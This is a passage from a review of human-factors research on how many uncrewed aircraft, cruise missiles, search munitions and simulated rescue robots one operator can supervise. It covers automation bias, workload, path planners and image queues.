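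Mitchell and colleagues infer that the number of vehicles anyone can supervise has a clear upper limit, because the operator always has to keep up with the situation. A good alarm sped up the response to system failures at Illinois, so it might raise that limit, but only for problems that the software can recognise. An aircraft that is flying perfectly toward a target that headquarters has just cancelled may not set off an alarm.

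### When approval becomes a habit

Management by consent makes a person review every proposal so that they can catch the software's mistakes. Tests by Dunlap (2006) suggest that this protection can weaken over time. Cummings and colleagues report that the operators in these tests supervised four, six or eight uncrewed combat aircraft in increasingly complex settings. Software proposed a plan, which could include targets and routes, and the operator could accept it, reject it or submit another.

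In one of the experiments, operators fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and under the higher levels of automation they killed more non-targets. Dunlap's final design limited each operator to four aircraft. Cummings and colleagues don't say how large the increase in non-targets killed was, or whether it was the reason for the limit.

This is automation bias, which Cummings and colleagues also partly blame for the Patriot shootdowns. Unlike the Patriot crews, Dunlap's operators had to approve the errors themselves, but they had come to press the button without making a decision.

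Checking a proposal takes time and rarely changes anything if the software is usually right, so each correct proposal makes the next check seem less worthwhile. As the software improves, operators can therefore become less prepared for its remaining mistakes. If it is often wrong, they start to ignore it.

More aircraft make the problem worse even for a conscientious operator. Suppose each aircraft sends a proposal every two minutes and a proper check takes 25 seconds. With four aircraft, checking takes 100 seconds out of every 120, which is just possible. With eight, it would take 200, so the operator can check at most 60% of the proposals and must delay the rest or approve them unread. An operator who approves the rest unread appears to handle twice as many aircraft, but lets through about five mistakes an hour if one proposal in 20 is wrong.

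Cummings and Mitchell think automation bias also affected the MIT operators. Those working by exception had the best grasp of what was happening, probably because they had less to do, yet they destroyed more wrong targets than operators with the timeline or the forecast. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target through the chat box, but the software's firing rules covered only whether an aircraft was armed, at its assigned target and within its time window, so the operator had to notice the cancellation and prevent the strike.

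Operators destroyed only eight wrong targets in the whole experiment, too few to prove the point, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Operators with the plain table also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups, even though they had no automatic firing to trust. The effect of tempo is clearer. Seven of the eight errors happened in the busier mission, although it nominally gave each operator only three chances to make one, compared with two in the other mission.

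Dunlap's tests and the Air Force's 2002 experiment, where operators managing by exception missed more of the aid's false alarms, are therefore the best evidence that automation can raise the number of vehicles while making decisions worse. This does not always happen, since Nelson's operators identified as many targets with five aircraft as with three, although their performance suffered in other ways. The danger seems greatest when the operator's main job is to catch a rare mistake. Cummings and Mitchell so suggest that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, where the consequences of a mistake are too serious, but more appropriate for reconnaissance.

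### Checking takes time too

Operators who do check the software can lose the time it was supposed to save. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise later Air Force experiments. In one, operators planned routes for one or three aircraft with three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they spent the time verifying an aid they knew to be imperfect. Ruff and Calhoun propose a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation, so that operators can check it without redoing the work.

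Another experiment automated two linked jobs, dividing new photography tasks among the aircraft and then changing the aircraft's routes to match. Each job had either low or high automation. Operators finished both jobs faster when the levels were similar than when one job was highly automated and the other wasn't. Similar levels also worked better in a follow-up with a heavier workload. Ruff and Calhoun think that operators in the mixed conditions lost track of what the software would do and what it left to them. Choosing the best level for each job separately can therefore produce a bad combination.

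A slower switch between aircraft can also help the operator. The Air Force tested a display that replaced the usual instant cut between cameras. The picture seemed to pull back from the first aircraft to a view from about 12,000 feet, then descend to the second. Although this delayed the new picture by several seconds, operators made better decisions about where to point the camera. Results were better when operators could look around from the high view and choose when to descend than when the transition was fully automatic.

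In an Air Force flight test described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*, one pilot controlled four Predators and could attack a target with one while the other three circled. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so the pilot did not have to watch four cameras. If each Predator normally needs a pilot and a sensor operator, this arrangement cut the crew for four aircraft from eight people to five by removing three pilots.

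## Missiles that fly themselves, and nine studies compared

The MIT operators spent much of their time keeping four strike aircraft on schedule and out of danger. A cruise missile needs less attention because it flies its own route and doesn't come back. Mary Cummings, who also worked on the MIT experiment, and Stephanie Guerlain tested how many missiles one person could supervise and put the number at twelve. That is the highest figure in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 comparison of nine studies, and the paper's conclusions depend heavily on it.

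### Redirecting missiles in flight

The Tomahawk is a U.S. Navy cruise missile that can strike within metres of a target more than 1,000 miles away. Nobody could change the course of earlier versions after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can be given a new target in flight, so someone has to decide which missile to divert if, for example, a more urgent target appears or a missile headed for an important target fails.

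*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the simulated control station. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a chat box and a "decision matrix", a table of the missiles that could still change target and where each could go. When a new target appeared, the operator chose a missile for it, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors.

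The operator never steered a missile or drew a route, and the only vehicle handling left was reading the missiles' status messages. The rest of the work was a judgment task, but a narrower one than the Illinois pilots had, because the operator didn't have to search a camera image or identify what was in it.

Forty-two Navy personnel, in groups of about 14, each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every two or four minutes. Cummings and Guerlain measured how quickly and how well the operators made decisions, and how much of the time they were busy. The operators also answered questions in a chat box, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30. Slow answers suggested that an operator had little attention to spare, and wrong answers suggested poor situation awareness.

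Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators with 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those with 8 or 12, at both tempos. The operators with 16 also had poorer situation awareness and no spare time. Twelve was the largest number tested at which performance did not drop.

The decline began before operators were busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite this experiment and two others for the rule that performance drops significantly once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. One explanation is that problems have to queue. If they arrive at random, an operator who is busy 70% of the time is already occupied when seven out of ten of them arrive. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with the operator busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average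 time it takes to solve a problem. The average wait is equal to the average solving time when the operator is busy 50% of the time, 2.3 times as long at 70%, and nine times as long at 90%.

### How firm is twelve?

The experiment did not test 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so it only places the limit somewhere from 12 to 15. It also measured a decline between groups, not whether each group met a required standard. Operators with 16 missiles might have been significantly worse than the others but still good enough for some missions, and operators with 12 might have been too slow for others.

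The timing of the work also made it easier for one operator to supervise many missiles. New targets appeared every two or four minutes, however many missiles were in the air. Doubling the missiles gave the operator more candidates to compare and more status messages, but no more targets to assign. On the slower schedule, the operator had four minutes for each new target. If each of 12 missiles had needed its own decision every four minutes, the operator would have had 20 seconds for each decision.

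Some of the operators' difficulties came from the chat box. They had been told repeatedly to put redirecting missiles first and chat last, yet many answered every question before turning to an urgent target. Cummings classed operators as "chatty" if they were still answering ten seconds after the notice of a new target, and found that they tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.29). She calls the analysis exploratory, and it may be weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.008 fits about 82 observations, not 42, so the calculation probably counts almost everyone twice, once at each tempo. Still, the questions meant to measure the operators' workload may have been adding to it.

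Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, repeated the comparison of 8, 12 and 16 missiles with 42 University of Virginia students, some of whom used the matrix. The matrix helped, but the results did not confirm the earlier estimates of how many missiles a person could handle, possibly because the participants were students rather than Navy personnel. Even so, this second experiment of the same size did not support the most optimistic number in the 2007 comparison.

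### Munitions that hunt together

The next highest figure for uncrewed vehicles is eight, for a weapon that was still largely an idea. A wide-area search munition flies around looking for a target and destroys it by hitting it. Lewis, Sycara and Scerri (2009), in *Scaling Up Wide-Area-Search-Munition Teams*, describe the first of these munitions, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which worked alone and without an operator. A small jet engine kept it in the air for up to 30 minutes while it flew a programmed search pattern, scanned the ground with laser radar and used automatic target recognition to pick out targets.

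Later researchers wanted the munitions to work together under human direction. The U.S. Air Force sponsors of one project imagined hundreds or even thousands of them supporting troops, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment*. In *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) simulated 200 munitions that shared information and divided up the work of finding and destroying ground targets.

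In *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*, Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues (2006) proposed that one operator could effectively control eight munitions. The operator would set goals, and the munitions would detect targets and choose among themselves which one should attack. Neither ability was operational at the time, so the figure of eight is a projection that assumes software does most of the operator's work, including much of the judgment. Eight is far below 200, so the coordination software can't have been the limit.

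Three Air Force researchers, Carretta, Warfield and Patzek (2009), later tested the idea on people in *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*. Twelve men each controlled groups of 4, 8 and 16 simulated munitions, picking out targets on a map and attacking them in two modes. In the manual mode, they authorised each munition separately and it flew straight to its target. In the cooperative mode, they authorised the whole attack at once and software timed it, sending some munitions on longer routes so that all of them struck at the same time. Each man did nine trials with each combination of mode and group size.

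In each cell below, the first figure is for the cooperative mode and the second for the manual mode.

| Average | 4 munitions | 8 munitions | 16 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority targets hit | 3.3 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 12.3 / 12.5 |
| Time to plan the attack | 22 / 39 s | 36 / 61 s | 70 / 105 s |
| Spread of the strikes in time | 2 / 10 s | 1 / 18 s | 9 / 27 s |
| Rated workload, out of 100 | 14 / 29 | 15 / 39 | 21 / 51 |

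If the only requirement is to hit the targets, one operator could manage at least 16 munitions with or without the software's help. If planning the attack must take no more than a minute on average, the operator could manage eight with the software but only four without it. If the strikes must land within a few seconds of each other, so that the enemy has no time to react, even four is too many in the manual mode.

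The software made the work feel so much easier that the men rated handling 16 munitions in the cooperative mode as less work than handling four in the manual mode. They showed no sign of being overwhelmed by the larger groups. Planning took about 5.6 seconds per munition with four and 4.4 with 16, so total planning time grew a little more slowly than the number of munitions.

But the judgment was easy. A poster next to the laptop showed the possible targets, and the 12 men made only two false attacks in total. Each trial was also a single attack, planned and then carried out, with no stream of new orders while the weapons were in the air. The results show how many weapons one person can supervise when software flies them and the targets are easy to recognise. They don't support eight as a limit, since nothing in particular went wrong at eight or just above it.

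### The nine studies in one table

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues asked whether differences in automation could explain why an operator could control one vehicle in some experiments and a dozen in others. For each study, they took the largest number of vehicles that an operator had controlled effectively and estimated the level of automation in each of the three control loops. They also included a 1997 study of air traffic control by Hilburn and colleagues, because a controller also supervises many aircraft without flying them. That study has no entry for mission management, since a controller's main job is to keep aircraft safe rather than to decide their missions.

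The levels run from I, where the operator decides without help, to VI, where the computer acts alone. Level IV is management by consent and level V is management by exception.

| Study | Motion control | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois pilots, joystick | VI | I | I | 1 |
| Illinois pilots, autopilot | VI | IV | I | 2 |
| Illinois pilots, alarms and spoken messages | VI | I | IV | 2 |
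| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 and 2004 | VI | IV–V | IV | 4 |
| Dunlap, 2006 | VI | IV | IV | 4 |
| MIT, attacking air defences | VI | IV | III–IV | 5 |
| Lewis and colleagues, search munitions | VI | VI | IV–V | 8 |
| Cummings and Guerlain, Tomahawk | VI | VI | IV | 12 |
| Hilburn and colleagues, air traffic control | VI | V | none | 11 |

Motion control is at level VI in every row because all the researchers had automated it, mostly without discussing it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues saw the remaining obstacle to automating it in practice as cultural, since the technology already existed but some organisations insisted on having a human fly. Because the level is the same in every study, it can't explain why the number of vehicles was two in one study and twelve in another.

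The first pattern they found is a plateau at four or five vehicles when operators have some automated help with navigation and management by consent for the mission. They attribute it to the order of the control loops, since local navigation still takes the operator's attention away from the mission.

The second pattern is a jump to between 8 and 12 vehicles per operator. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that it appears only when operators use management by exception in the navigation or mission management loop. Their table doesn't quite fit that description, because the Tomahawk operators approved every change of target and the missiles navigated with no operator veto. More accurately, the high numbers appear when at least one of these two loops can run without the operator's approval.

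### How much the pattern can bear

The plateau partly reflects what researchers chose to test, and three of the numbers behind it are not independent measurements of the same limit. Ruff and colleagues never gave anyone more than four aircraft, so four was the highest number they could have found. Dunlap tried up to eight and then limited the design to four. The MIT operators always had four aircraft, and the five in the table is an estimate from a model.

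The lowest figures have a similar problem. The Illinois pilots flew only one or two aircraft, so no condition could have scored above two. All three Illinois rows could be 2, or all three could be 1, depending on whether assigned targets or hidden bunkers count. The figure of 11 for air traffic control may also be a tested load rather than a limit, because Cummings and Guerlain compared their own result with a finding that controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

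The levels are also uncertain. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned them afterwards, to experiments that other people had mostly designed to answer other questions, and they call the levels approximate. Some are hard to defend. They rated the Illinois alarms as management by consent in the mission loop, but an alarm that signals a system failure doesn't give the operator a proposed action to approve, and it concerns the aircraft's health more than its mission. They gave the Tomahawk station the same level, although its matrix of available missiles and their possible targets seems closer to level II or III.

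The table also has fewer independent results than rows. The first three rows come from a single experiment, and the fourth combines several. About seven separate sources therefore cover three loops and several levels, and their simulations used different missions and definitions of success.

Even if every entry is right, mission management can't explain the spread in vehicle numbers, because it is at level IV in studies with two, four and twelve vehicles. Something else must separate those studies, and navigation is an obvious candidate. It is at level I for the Illinois pilots with alarms, level IV for Dunlap's operators and level VI for the Tomahawk. Ruff's experiments included management by exception for routes, which should have raised the number if exception alone were enough, but they used at most four aircraft and so couldn't have shown the increase.

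The other possible explanation is the mission. Both studies with level VI navigation used one-way weapons. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that such weapons fly fast and carry limited fuel, leaving a person little time to do more than set goals. A Tomahawk operator doesn't plan a flight home or study live pictures from the missile. A reconnaissance aircraft with equally good navigation would keep sending pictures, possibly for hours, that someone would have to interpret.

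We can't separate these two explanations using the table, because navigation and mission change together. It has no reconnaissance aircraft at level VI in navigation, and no missile whose operator must approve its route. Air traffic controllers supervise aircraft that aren't weapons and that land after each flight, but these aircraft aren't comparable to uncrewed vehicles. Each has a crew on board to fly it, carry out the controller's instructions and deal with problems, so a controller with 11 aircraft is supervising at least 11 other people.

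A better test would keep the mission the same and change only the navigation, with enough vehicles for performance to fail in every condition. The Illinois experiment did part of this at a small scale. The autopilot clearly helped, but inspecting targets remained just as demanding. This gives some reason to think the 2007 finding is right that automating navigation lets people supervise more vehicles, but no reason to expect that they can supervise twelve.

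Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also write that they meant only to show that capacity probably rises as automation improves, not to set a theoretical maximum for any level of automation. They add that, except in air traffic control, each study used only one kind of vehicle, and that real operators work in teams and may have to supervise several kinds at once. Teamwork or a mix of vehicles could change the number one operator can supervise.

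### When one more aircraft costs more than it brings

The estimate of five aircraft for the air-defence mission came from a penalty score of the kind described earlier, which counts fuel, missed targets and delays. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007) uses this score to relate an operator's performance to the mission's overall penalty.

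To find the number of aircraft with the lowest cost, they combined results from people in a simulator with simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly makes random changes to a solution and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also accepts some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a solution that is better only than its neighbours.

An invented example shows why such a cost can have a lowest point. Suppose fuel costs 10 per aircraft. Missed targets cost 120 with one aircraft, 60 with two and 40 with three. Delays cost 2 with one aircraft and grow with the square of the number of aircraft, because aircraft increasingly wait for each other.

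| Aircraft | Fuel | Missed targets | Delays | Total | Total with a perfect operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 120 | 2 | 132 | 130 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 8 | 88 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 18 | 88 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 32 | 102 | 70 |
| 5 | 50 | 24 | 50 | 124 | 74 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 72 | 152 | 80 |

A second and third aircraft are worth adding because they reach targets that one would miss. After that, each additional aircraft reaches fewer additional targets and causes more delay. A perfect operator, who never keeps an aircraft waiting, would do best with three or four and lose little by adding a fifth. A real operator does best with two or three, and with six the mission costs more than with one.

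In the actual model, the best number for the air-defence mission was between two and four aircraft, and performance worsened markedly beyond about five. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* lists five as the operator's capacity, which is reasonable if capacity means the most aircraft one person can supervise before performance breaks down. A commander who wanted the cheapest mission would choose a smaller number, while one who might lose a crew to a missed air-defence site might choose a larger one. In the invented example, doubling the cost of missed targets moves the best number from two or three to three, and makes four almost as good.

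The delays depend a lot on what the operator sees on the screen. In the MIT experiment, Cummings and Mitchell found that an aircraft needing attention waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. In the busier mission, the waits cut predicted capacity by up to 67%, compared with 36% under management by exception. For operators who had the forecast of busy periods, the corrected prediction fell below the four aircraft they had been given.

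## Searching with up to 24 ground robots: automating the driving, then the spotting

In the 2007 comparison, the uncrewed vehicles with the best navigation were also one-way weapons, so the table could not show whether the navigation or the mission had raised the number one operator could supervise. A group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, including some of the researchers who had proposed one operator for eight munitions, ran a fairer test. They kept the mission the same, a search for disaster victims inside a building, and automated one part of the operator's work at a time. They automated the driving first, then tried to automate some of the spotting.

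### The simulated search

The robots were simulated Pioneers, small wheeled machines that each carried a camera and a laser range finder. They searched a maze from a 2006 robot rescue competition, made up of office-like rooms full of desks, chairs and bricks. The operator started without a map, and software built one from the laser scans as the robots moved.

The usual screen showed a small live picture from every robot, a large picture from the robot the operator had selected, and the map. The operator steered by clicking waypoints on the map and could drive a robot by hand if it got stuck.

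The laser map showed walls and furniture but was too coarse to show people, so the operator had to find victims on camera and then mark them on the map. The operator first had to recognize a victim in one of the small pictures. To work out where the victim was, the operator then had to select the robot, find it on the map, determine which way its camera was facing, and match a doorway or a desk in the picture to the same thing on the map.

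Some people are better at controlling multiple robots than others. Chien, Wang and Lewis, in *Effects of Spatial Ability on Multi-robot Control Tasks*, gave operators a paper test in which they imagined standing at one object, facing another, and pointing to a third. Those who scored higher reported a lower workload (a correlation of −0.36) and deleted fewer of their own marks.

### Splitting the driving from the looking

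*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) examined whether driving or spotting stops an operator from using more robots. Forty-five people took part, 15 in each of three conditions, and each person worked with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots.

- In the full task, the operator steered the robots by waypoints, watched the cameras and marked victims.
- In the exploration condition, the operator steered in the same way but only had to cover as much ground as possible.
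- In the search condition, the robots followed fixed paths, and the operator only worked the cameras and marked victims.

Lewis and Sycara explain in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* how to tell whether driving is the part to automate. If driving limits the operator, then as the number of robots grows, performance on driving will improve no faster than performance on the full task, while performance on spotting will improve faster.

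The search condition was hard to design because an operator can only find victims that the robots drive past. An automatic planner would have kept the robots constantly moving and covered more ground than a person could. Paths from the full task would have given operators clues to the victims' locations, since those robots had stopped wherever somebody found a victim. The researchers therefore replayed one representative run from the exploration condition for each team size. Operators could pause a robot while they marked a victim.

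In the full task, operators controlled four, eight or 12 robots. The number of victims found peaked sharply at eight, and the area covered also peaked there. As the team grew, each robot achieved less on average, and operators reported a higher workload at each step. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) had already reported the same rise and fall. Both papers place the limit for direct human control between eight and 12 robots.

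In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) report that operators who both drove 12 robots and searched for victims found only half as many victims as operators who just searched. They covered about as much ground as operators who just drove. Wang, Hsu and colleagues conclude that navigation was the limiting factor.

Full-task operators probably put the driving first and searched with whatever attention they had left, much as the Illinois pilots protected their main mission. That would be sensible, because a parked robot shows the operator nothing new.

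The doubling is a little uncertain because everyone who searched with 12 robots watched the same replayed run, so the result depends partly on how many victims the robots happened to pass in that run. Search-only operators marked victims more precisely than full-task operators did, but both groups became less precise as the number of robots grew. This suggests that some of the difficulty remained even when operators did not have to drive.

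### A planner for 24 robots

The next experiment automated the driving. Sixty two-person teams each searched with 24 robots for 25 minutes. In half of the teams, the operators set waypoints. In the other half, the robots planned their own paths, and the operators steered only to free stuck robots. The researchers also varied how the teams divided the robots. In half of the teams, each operator had 12 robots, and in the other half, the two operators shared all 24.

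Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, describe how the planner worked. It used a map divided into cells, each with an estimate of whether something was in the way. To plan a path, the software:

1. picked possible places to go, and scored each by how uncertain the map was around it and whether another robot was already planning to go there
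2. linked two places if a robot could probably drive between them
3. searched the network of links for the path that promised the most new information, with no extra credit for visiting a place twice
4. sent the finished path to some nearby robots, so that they could avoid collisions and search elsewhere

The planner did not use the camera pictures, so its paths might have given operators a worse view than steering by hand, which lets a person choose an angle that shows what is behind a desk. Automatic paths don't have to give a worse view, though. In *A comparison of performance on a tele-robotic search task*, people searched a real space with one real robot, which they either drove by hand or left to follow one of two automatic routes. Those whose robot kept to the left-hand wall found more of the targets that were fairly hard to identify.

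Wang and colleagues report these averages per team for half of the experiment:

| Measure | Waypoints | Automatic planner |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored | 639 m² | 793 m² |
| Victims found per 100 m² | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Error in marking a victim's position | 0.67 m | 0.52 m |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 19 s | 31 s |

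All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in victims per 100 m².

Two details in the original paper by Wang and colleagues need correcting. It gives the planner's area as 729.69 m², but only 792.69 m², the figure Chien and colleagues give, fits the paper's test statistic and its number of victims per square metre. It also assigns the planner results to pairs who shared all 24 robots, whereas Chien and colleagues assign them to pairs with 12 robots each. Chien and colleagues are probably right, since Wang and colleagues later describe the 31 seconds as the time for operators with their own robots. For pairs who shared 24 self-driving robots, Chien and colleagues report 17.1 victims and 768 m², neither of which differs significantly from the corresponding figure in the table.

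The planner covered more ground because it kept every robot busy. Operators who had to set waypoints gave six to eight of their 24 robots only one set of waypoints, then left them idle when they reached the end. Another three or four robots never received any. For much of the session, these teams were therefore using far fewer than 24 robots, just as the man at MIT dealt with two of his four aircraft at a time.

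### More ground, and more missed victims

With the planner, teams explored 24% more ground and found 29% more victims, so they found about as many per square metre as without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra victims came entirely from the extra ground.

Lewis and Sycara give a different account, writing that teams with the planner found more victims although the area searched did not differ significantly. If that were right, the planner would also have helped operators spot victims. But the numbers support the first account, at least for the teams in the table.

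The planner also brought more victims into view than the operators could mark. Victims left a camera's view unmarked 62% more often than with waypoints. This figure counts every unmarked pass, so it can include the same victim more than once. At the building's average density of 0.029 victims per square metre, the area the planner's robots explored held only about 23 victims, so many of them must have gone past a camera several times without anyone marking them.

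Assuming the same density, teams with the planner found roughly 16 of the 23 victims in the area they explored, and teams with waypoints found roughly 12 of 19. A waypoint team that spotted every victim in the area it explored would therefore have found six or seven more, while using the planner added three or four. This overstates the benefit of better spotting, because the laser may have mapped corners that no camera showed. But it suggests that even before the driving was automated, teams were missing victims they could have spotted.

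The planner affected workload less than it affected performance. Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning* that workload was lower with the planner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues, and Lewis and Sycara, nevertheless treat the drop as real and use it to explain why operators marked victims more accurately. The drop may have been small because operators spent the time they saved on waypoints watching robots that no longer stood still.

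Operators with the planner seem to have known less about where their robots were. They took 31 seconds to mark a victim after selecting the robot, compared with 19 seconds for operators with waypoints. An operator whose robots drive themselves first has to find out where a robot is and which way it is facing, which someone who had just sent it down a corridor would already know. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) warn from such measures, in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, that automatic path planning may weaken situation awareness.

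Another explanation, from Lewis and Sycara, is that operators with the planner may have known less about the map but more about the pictures, because they no longer had to study the map to set waypoints. These operators were faster when timed from the victim's first appearance on screen, rather than from when they selected the robot.

Finding victims' positions took up little of the session. Sixteen victims at 31 seconds each come to about eight minutes, out of the 50 minutes the two operators had between them. They had the rest of that time for watching 24 video feeds and occasionally freeing a stuck robot.

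Wang and colleagues had expected the robots to need plenty of help, but the robots explored just as much ground without any. The main difficulty was monitoring the cameras. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this work, so a robot that can go a whole session without help would have an almost unlimited fan-out, even though its operator would still have to look at its pictures.

### Sharing the robots and sharing the attention

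Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, found that when both operators had to set waypoints, pairs who shared 24 robots covered slightly less ground than pairs who took 12 each, and did not find more. The possible advantage of sharing is that when two people watch the same pictures, one can catch what the other misses.

The pairs who shared robots could organise themselves as they liked. With waypoints, nine of the 15 pairs split the robots between them and three controlled them jointly. With the planner, three split them and eight controlled them jointly. The other pairs had no clear strategy. Wang and colleagues report that joint pairs found more victims and marked them more accurately than pairs who split the robots, but also let more victims pass unmarked. Eight of the 11 joint pairs had the planner, compared with three of the 12 split pairs,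 so some of the joint pairs' advantage may have come from the planner.

Sharing robots also had a drawback, as operators who shared them deleted nearly half of their marks, compared with about 16% for operators with their own robots.

Software that managed the operator's attention did not change overall performance in *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, a separate MIT study in which 24 pairs of operators each searched with 24 robots. When an operator spent too long on one robot, the software either suggested switching to another or forced the switch.

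The Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon group had more success with robots that reported when they were stuck. Sycara and Lewis write in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that operators did better when the screen showed which robots needed help. They did worse when it showed only the oldest request than when it listed them all, even though every repair took the same amount of time.

In a second experiment, the repairs took different amounts of time, and one version of the screen put the quickest repair first. Operators who used this version missed fewer victims than those who saw the whole list, and made equally few false marks. Perhaps a long list of stuck robots distracted operators from the cameras. If so, how a screen presents vehicle handling can affect a judgment task even when the handling is easy.

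### Stored pictures instead of live video

With live video, an operator can spot a victim only while the victim is on screen. An operator who spends 30 seconds marking a victim on one camera may miss others on the remaining 11. The group therefore tried to let operators look at pictures in their own time.

Their first attempt borrowed from space exploration, where the link to a distant rover is too slow for live video. The operator sent a robot to a chosen spot to take a panorama, then searched the image when there was time. Lewis and Sycara report that in a test with four robots, operators found more victims with live video. The researchers expected panoramas to work better with more robots, because operators would have too much live video to watch. With 4, 8 and 12 robots, operators found similar numbers of victims using either method, but marked them less accurately with panoramas.

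The panoramas also left out most of what the cameras recorded, and the operator still had to decide where to take them. Brooks, Scerri and colleagues addressed both problems in *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*. Their robots drove themselves, and software searched all the video and picked out a small number of pictures for the operator. The researchers called this an *image queue*.

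The software gave each picture a priority by multiplying two numbers:

priority = *P* × *U*

*P* estimates how likely the picture is to contain a victim, on a scale from 0.1 to 1. A simple form of automatic target recognition calculated it by counting the pixels that matched the colours of the victims' shirts, trousers and skin. *U* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much ground in the picture the operator has not yet seen. A picture with *P* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.5 gets a priority of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it comes ahead of a picture of an apparently empty room that is entirely new (0.1 × 1 = 0.1).

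As the operator went through the pictures, the software lowered *U* for any others that showed the same ground and reordered the queue, which removed a lot of repetition. After 15 minutes of exploration, the ten best pictures covered 70% of the ground the robots had seen, and the first 100 covered 90%.

Thirty people each searched with 12 self-driving robots, using live video for 15 minutes and the queue for another 15. The building covered 5,026 m², too large for anyone to finish searching, and contained 100 victims.

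| Average per session | Live video | Image queue |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Times the operator drove a robot by hand | 16.1 | 0.9 |

The queue significantly reduced the number of missed victims but did not increase the number found. With live video, operators found 51% of the victims that appeared on camera, and with the queue they found 55%, so the improvement was modest.

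The effect on driving was much larger. With live video, operators took control of a robot about once a minute, although the robots drove themselves. Robots were equally likely to get stuck in both conditions, so stuck robots can't explain the difference. Brooks and colleagues think that operators drove a robot by hand mainly to find out where it was, by watching which way it moved on the map. They also had to stop it to mark a victim precisely.

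In those takeovers, operators had to handle the vehicle to complete a judgment task, as when they reposition a Shadow because a building hides the road. Better automated driving would not have prevented the takeovers, but the queue did, because each picture came with enough information to locate the victim without taking control of the robot.

The queue also leaves operators somewhat less aware of what is happening now, which Brooks and colleagues acknowledge as the tradeoff for a better overview. This matters little in a search for trapped victims, who will still be there when the operator reaches the picture five minutes later, but a truck may have driven away by then.

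### Boxes around possible victims

Brooks and colleagues also tested whether the software should show operators what it had found. Some operators using the queue saw a box around each possible victim, while the others saw no boxes. The software used its estimates to rank the pictures for both groups.

Operators who saw the boxes made 53% more false marks than those who did not, missed just as many victims, and reported a significantly higher workload.

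One reason was that many of the boxes were wrong. The colour detector was unrealistically accurate in the simulator, so Brooks and colleagues added false alarms at a rate they considered realistic for real pictures. The software drew a box whenever *P* was above 30%. When *P* was lower, it still drew a box at a random place in one picture out of five.

This is a worse aid than it sounds. Suppose that 10 pictures out of 100 contain a victim and the software correctly boxes all ten. It also puts false boxes on 18 of the other 90. The software is then right about 82 pictures out of 100, which is above the rough threshold of 80% that McCarley and Wickens suggest for useful automation. But only 10 of its 28 boxes contain a victim. An operator who checks every box spends most of that effort on nothing. (The real proportion would have been better near the front of the queue, where the software put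 its likeliest pictures.)

Operators without boxes had the same pictures to look through but did not have to reject the software's mistakes. Brooks and colleagues suggest that separating true boxes from false ones took a lot of mental effort, which would explain the higher workload. Similarly, when the Illinois pilots were busy, they handled system failures worse with an unreliable alarm than with no alarm.

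The other reason is that the software did not use the operator's marks when it ordered the queue, so *P* stayed high even after the operator had marked a victim. A new picture of the same victim with *P* = 1 and only a little new ground, say *U* = 0.2, would get a priority of 0.2, ahead of an entirely new room in which the software detected nobody. Operators therefore kept seeing victims they had already marked, and those who saw boxes often marked the same person two or three times.

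Brooks and colleagues counted repeated marks on the same victim as false, so the 53% increase in false marks includes some marks on real people. The ranking sent repeated pictures to both groups, so the boxes must have contributed to the increase, perhaps by making a victim who was already marked look new. Without separate counts for repeated marks and marks on empty floor, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the false alarms.

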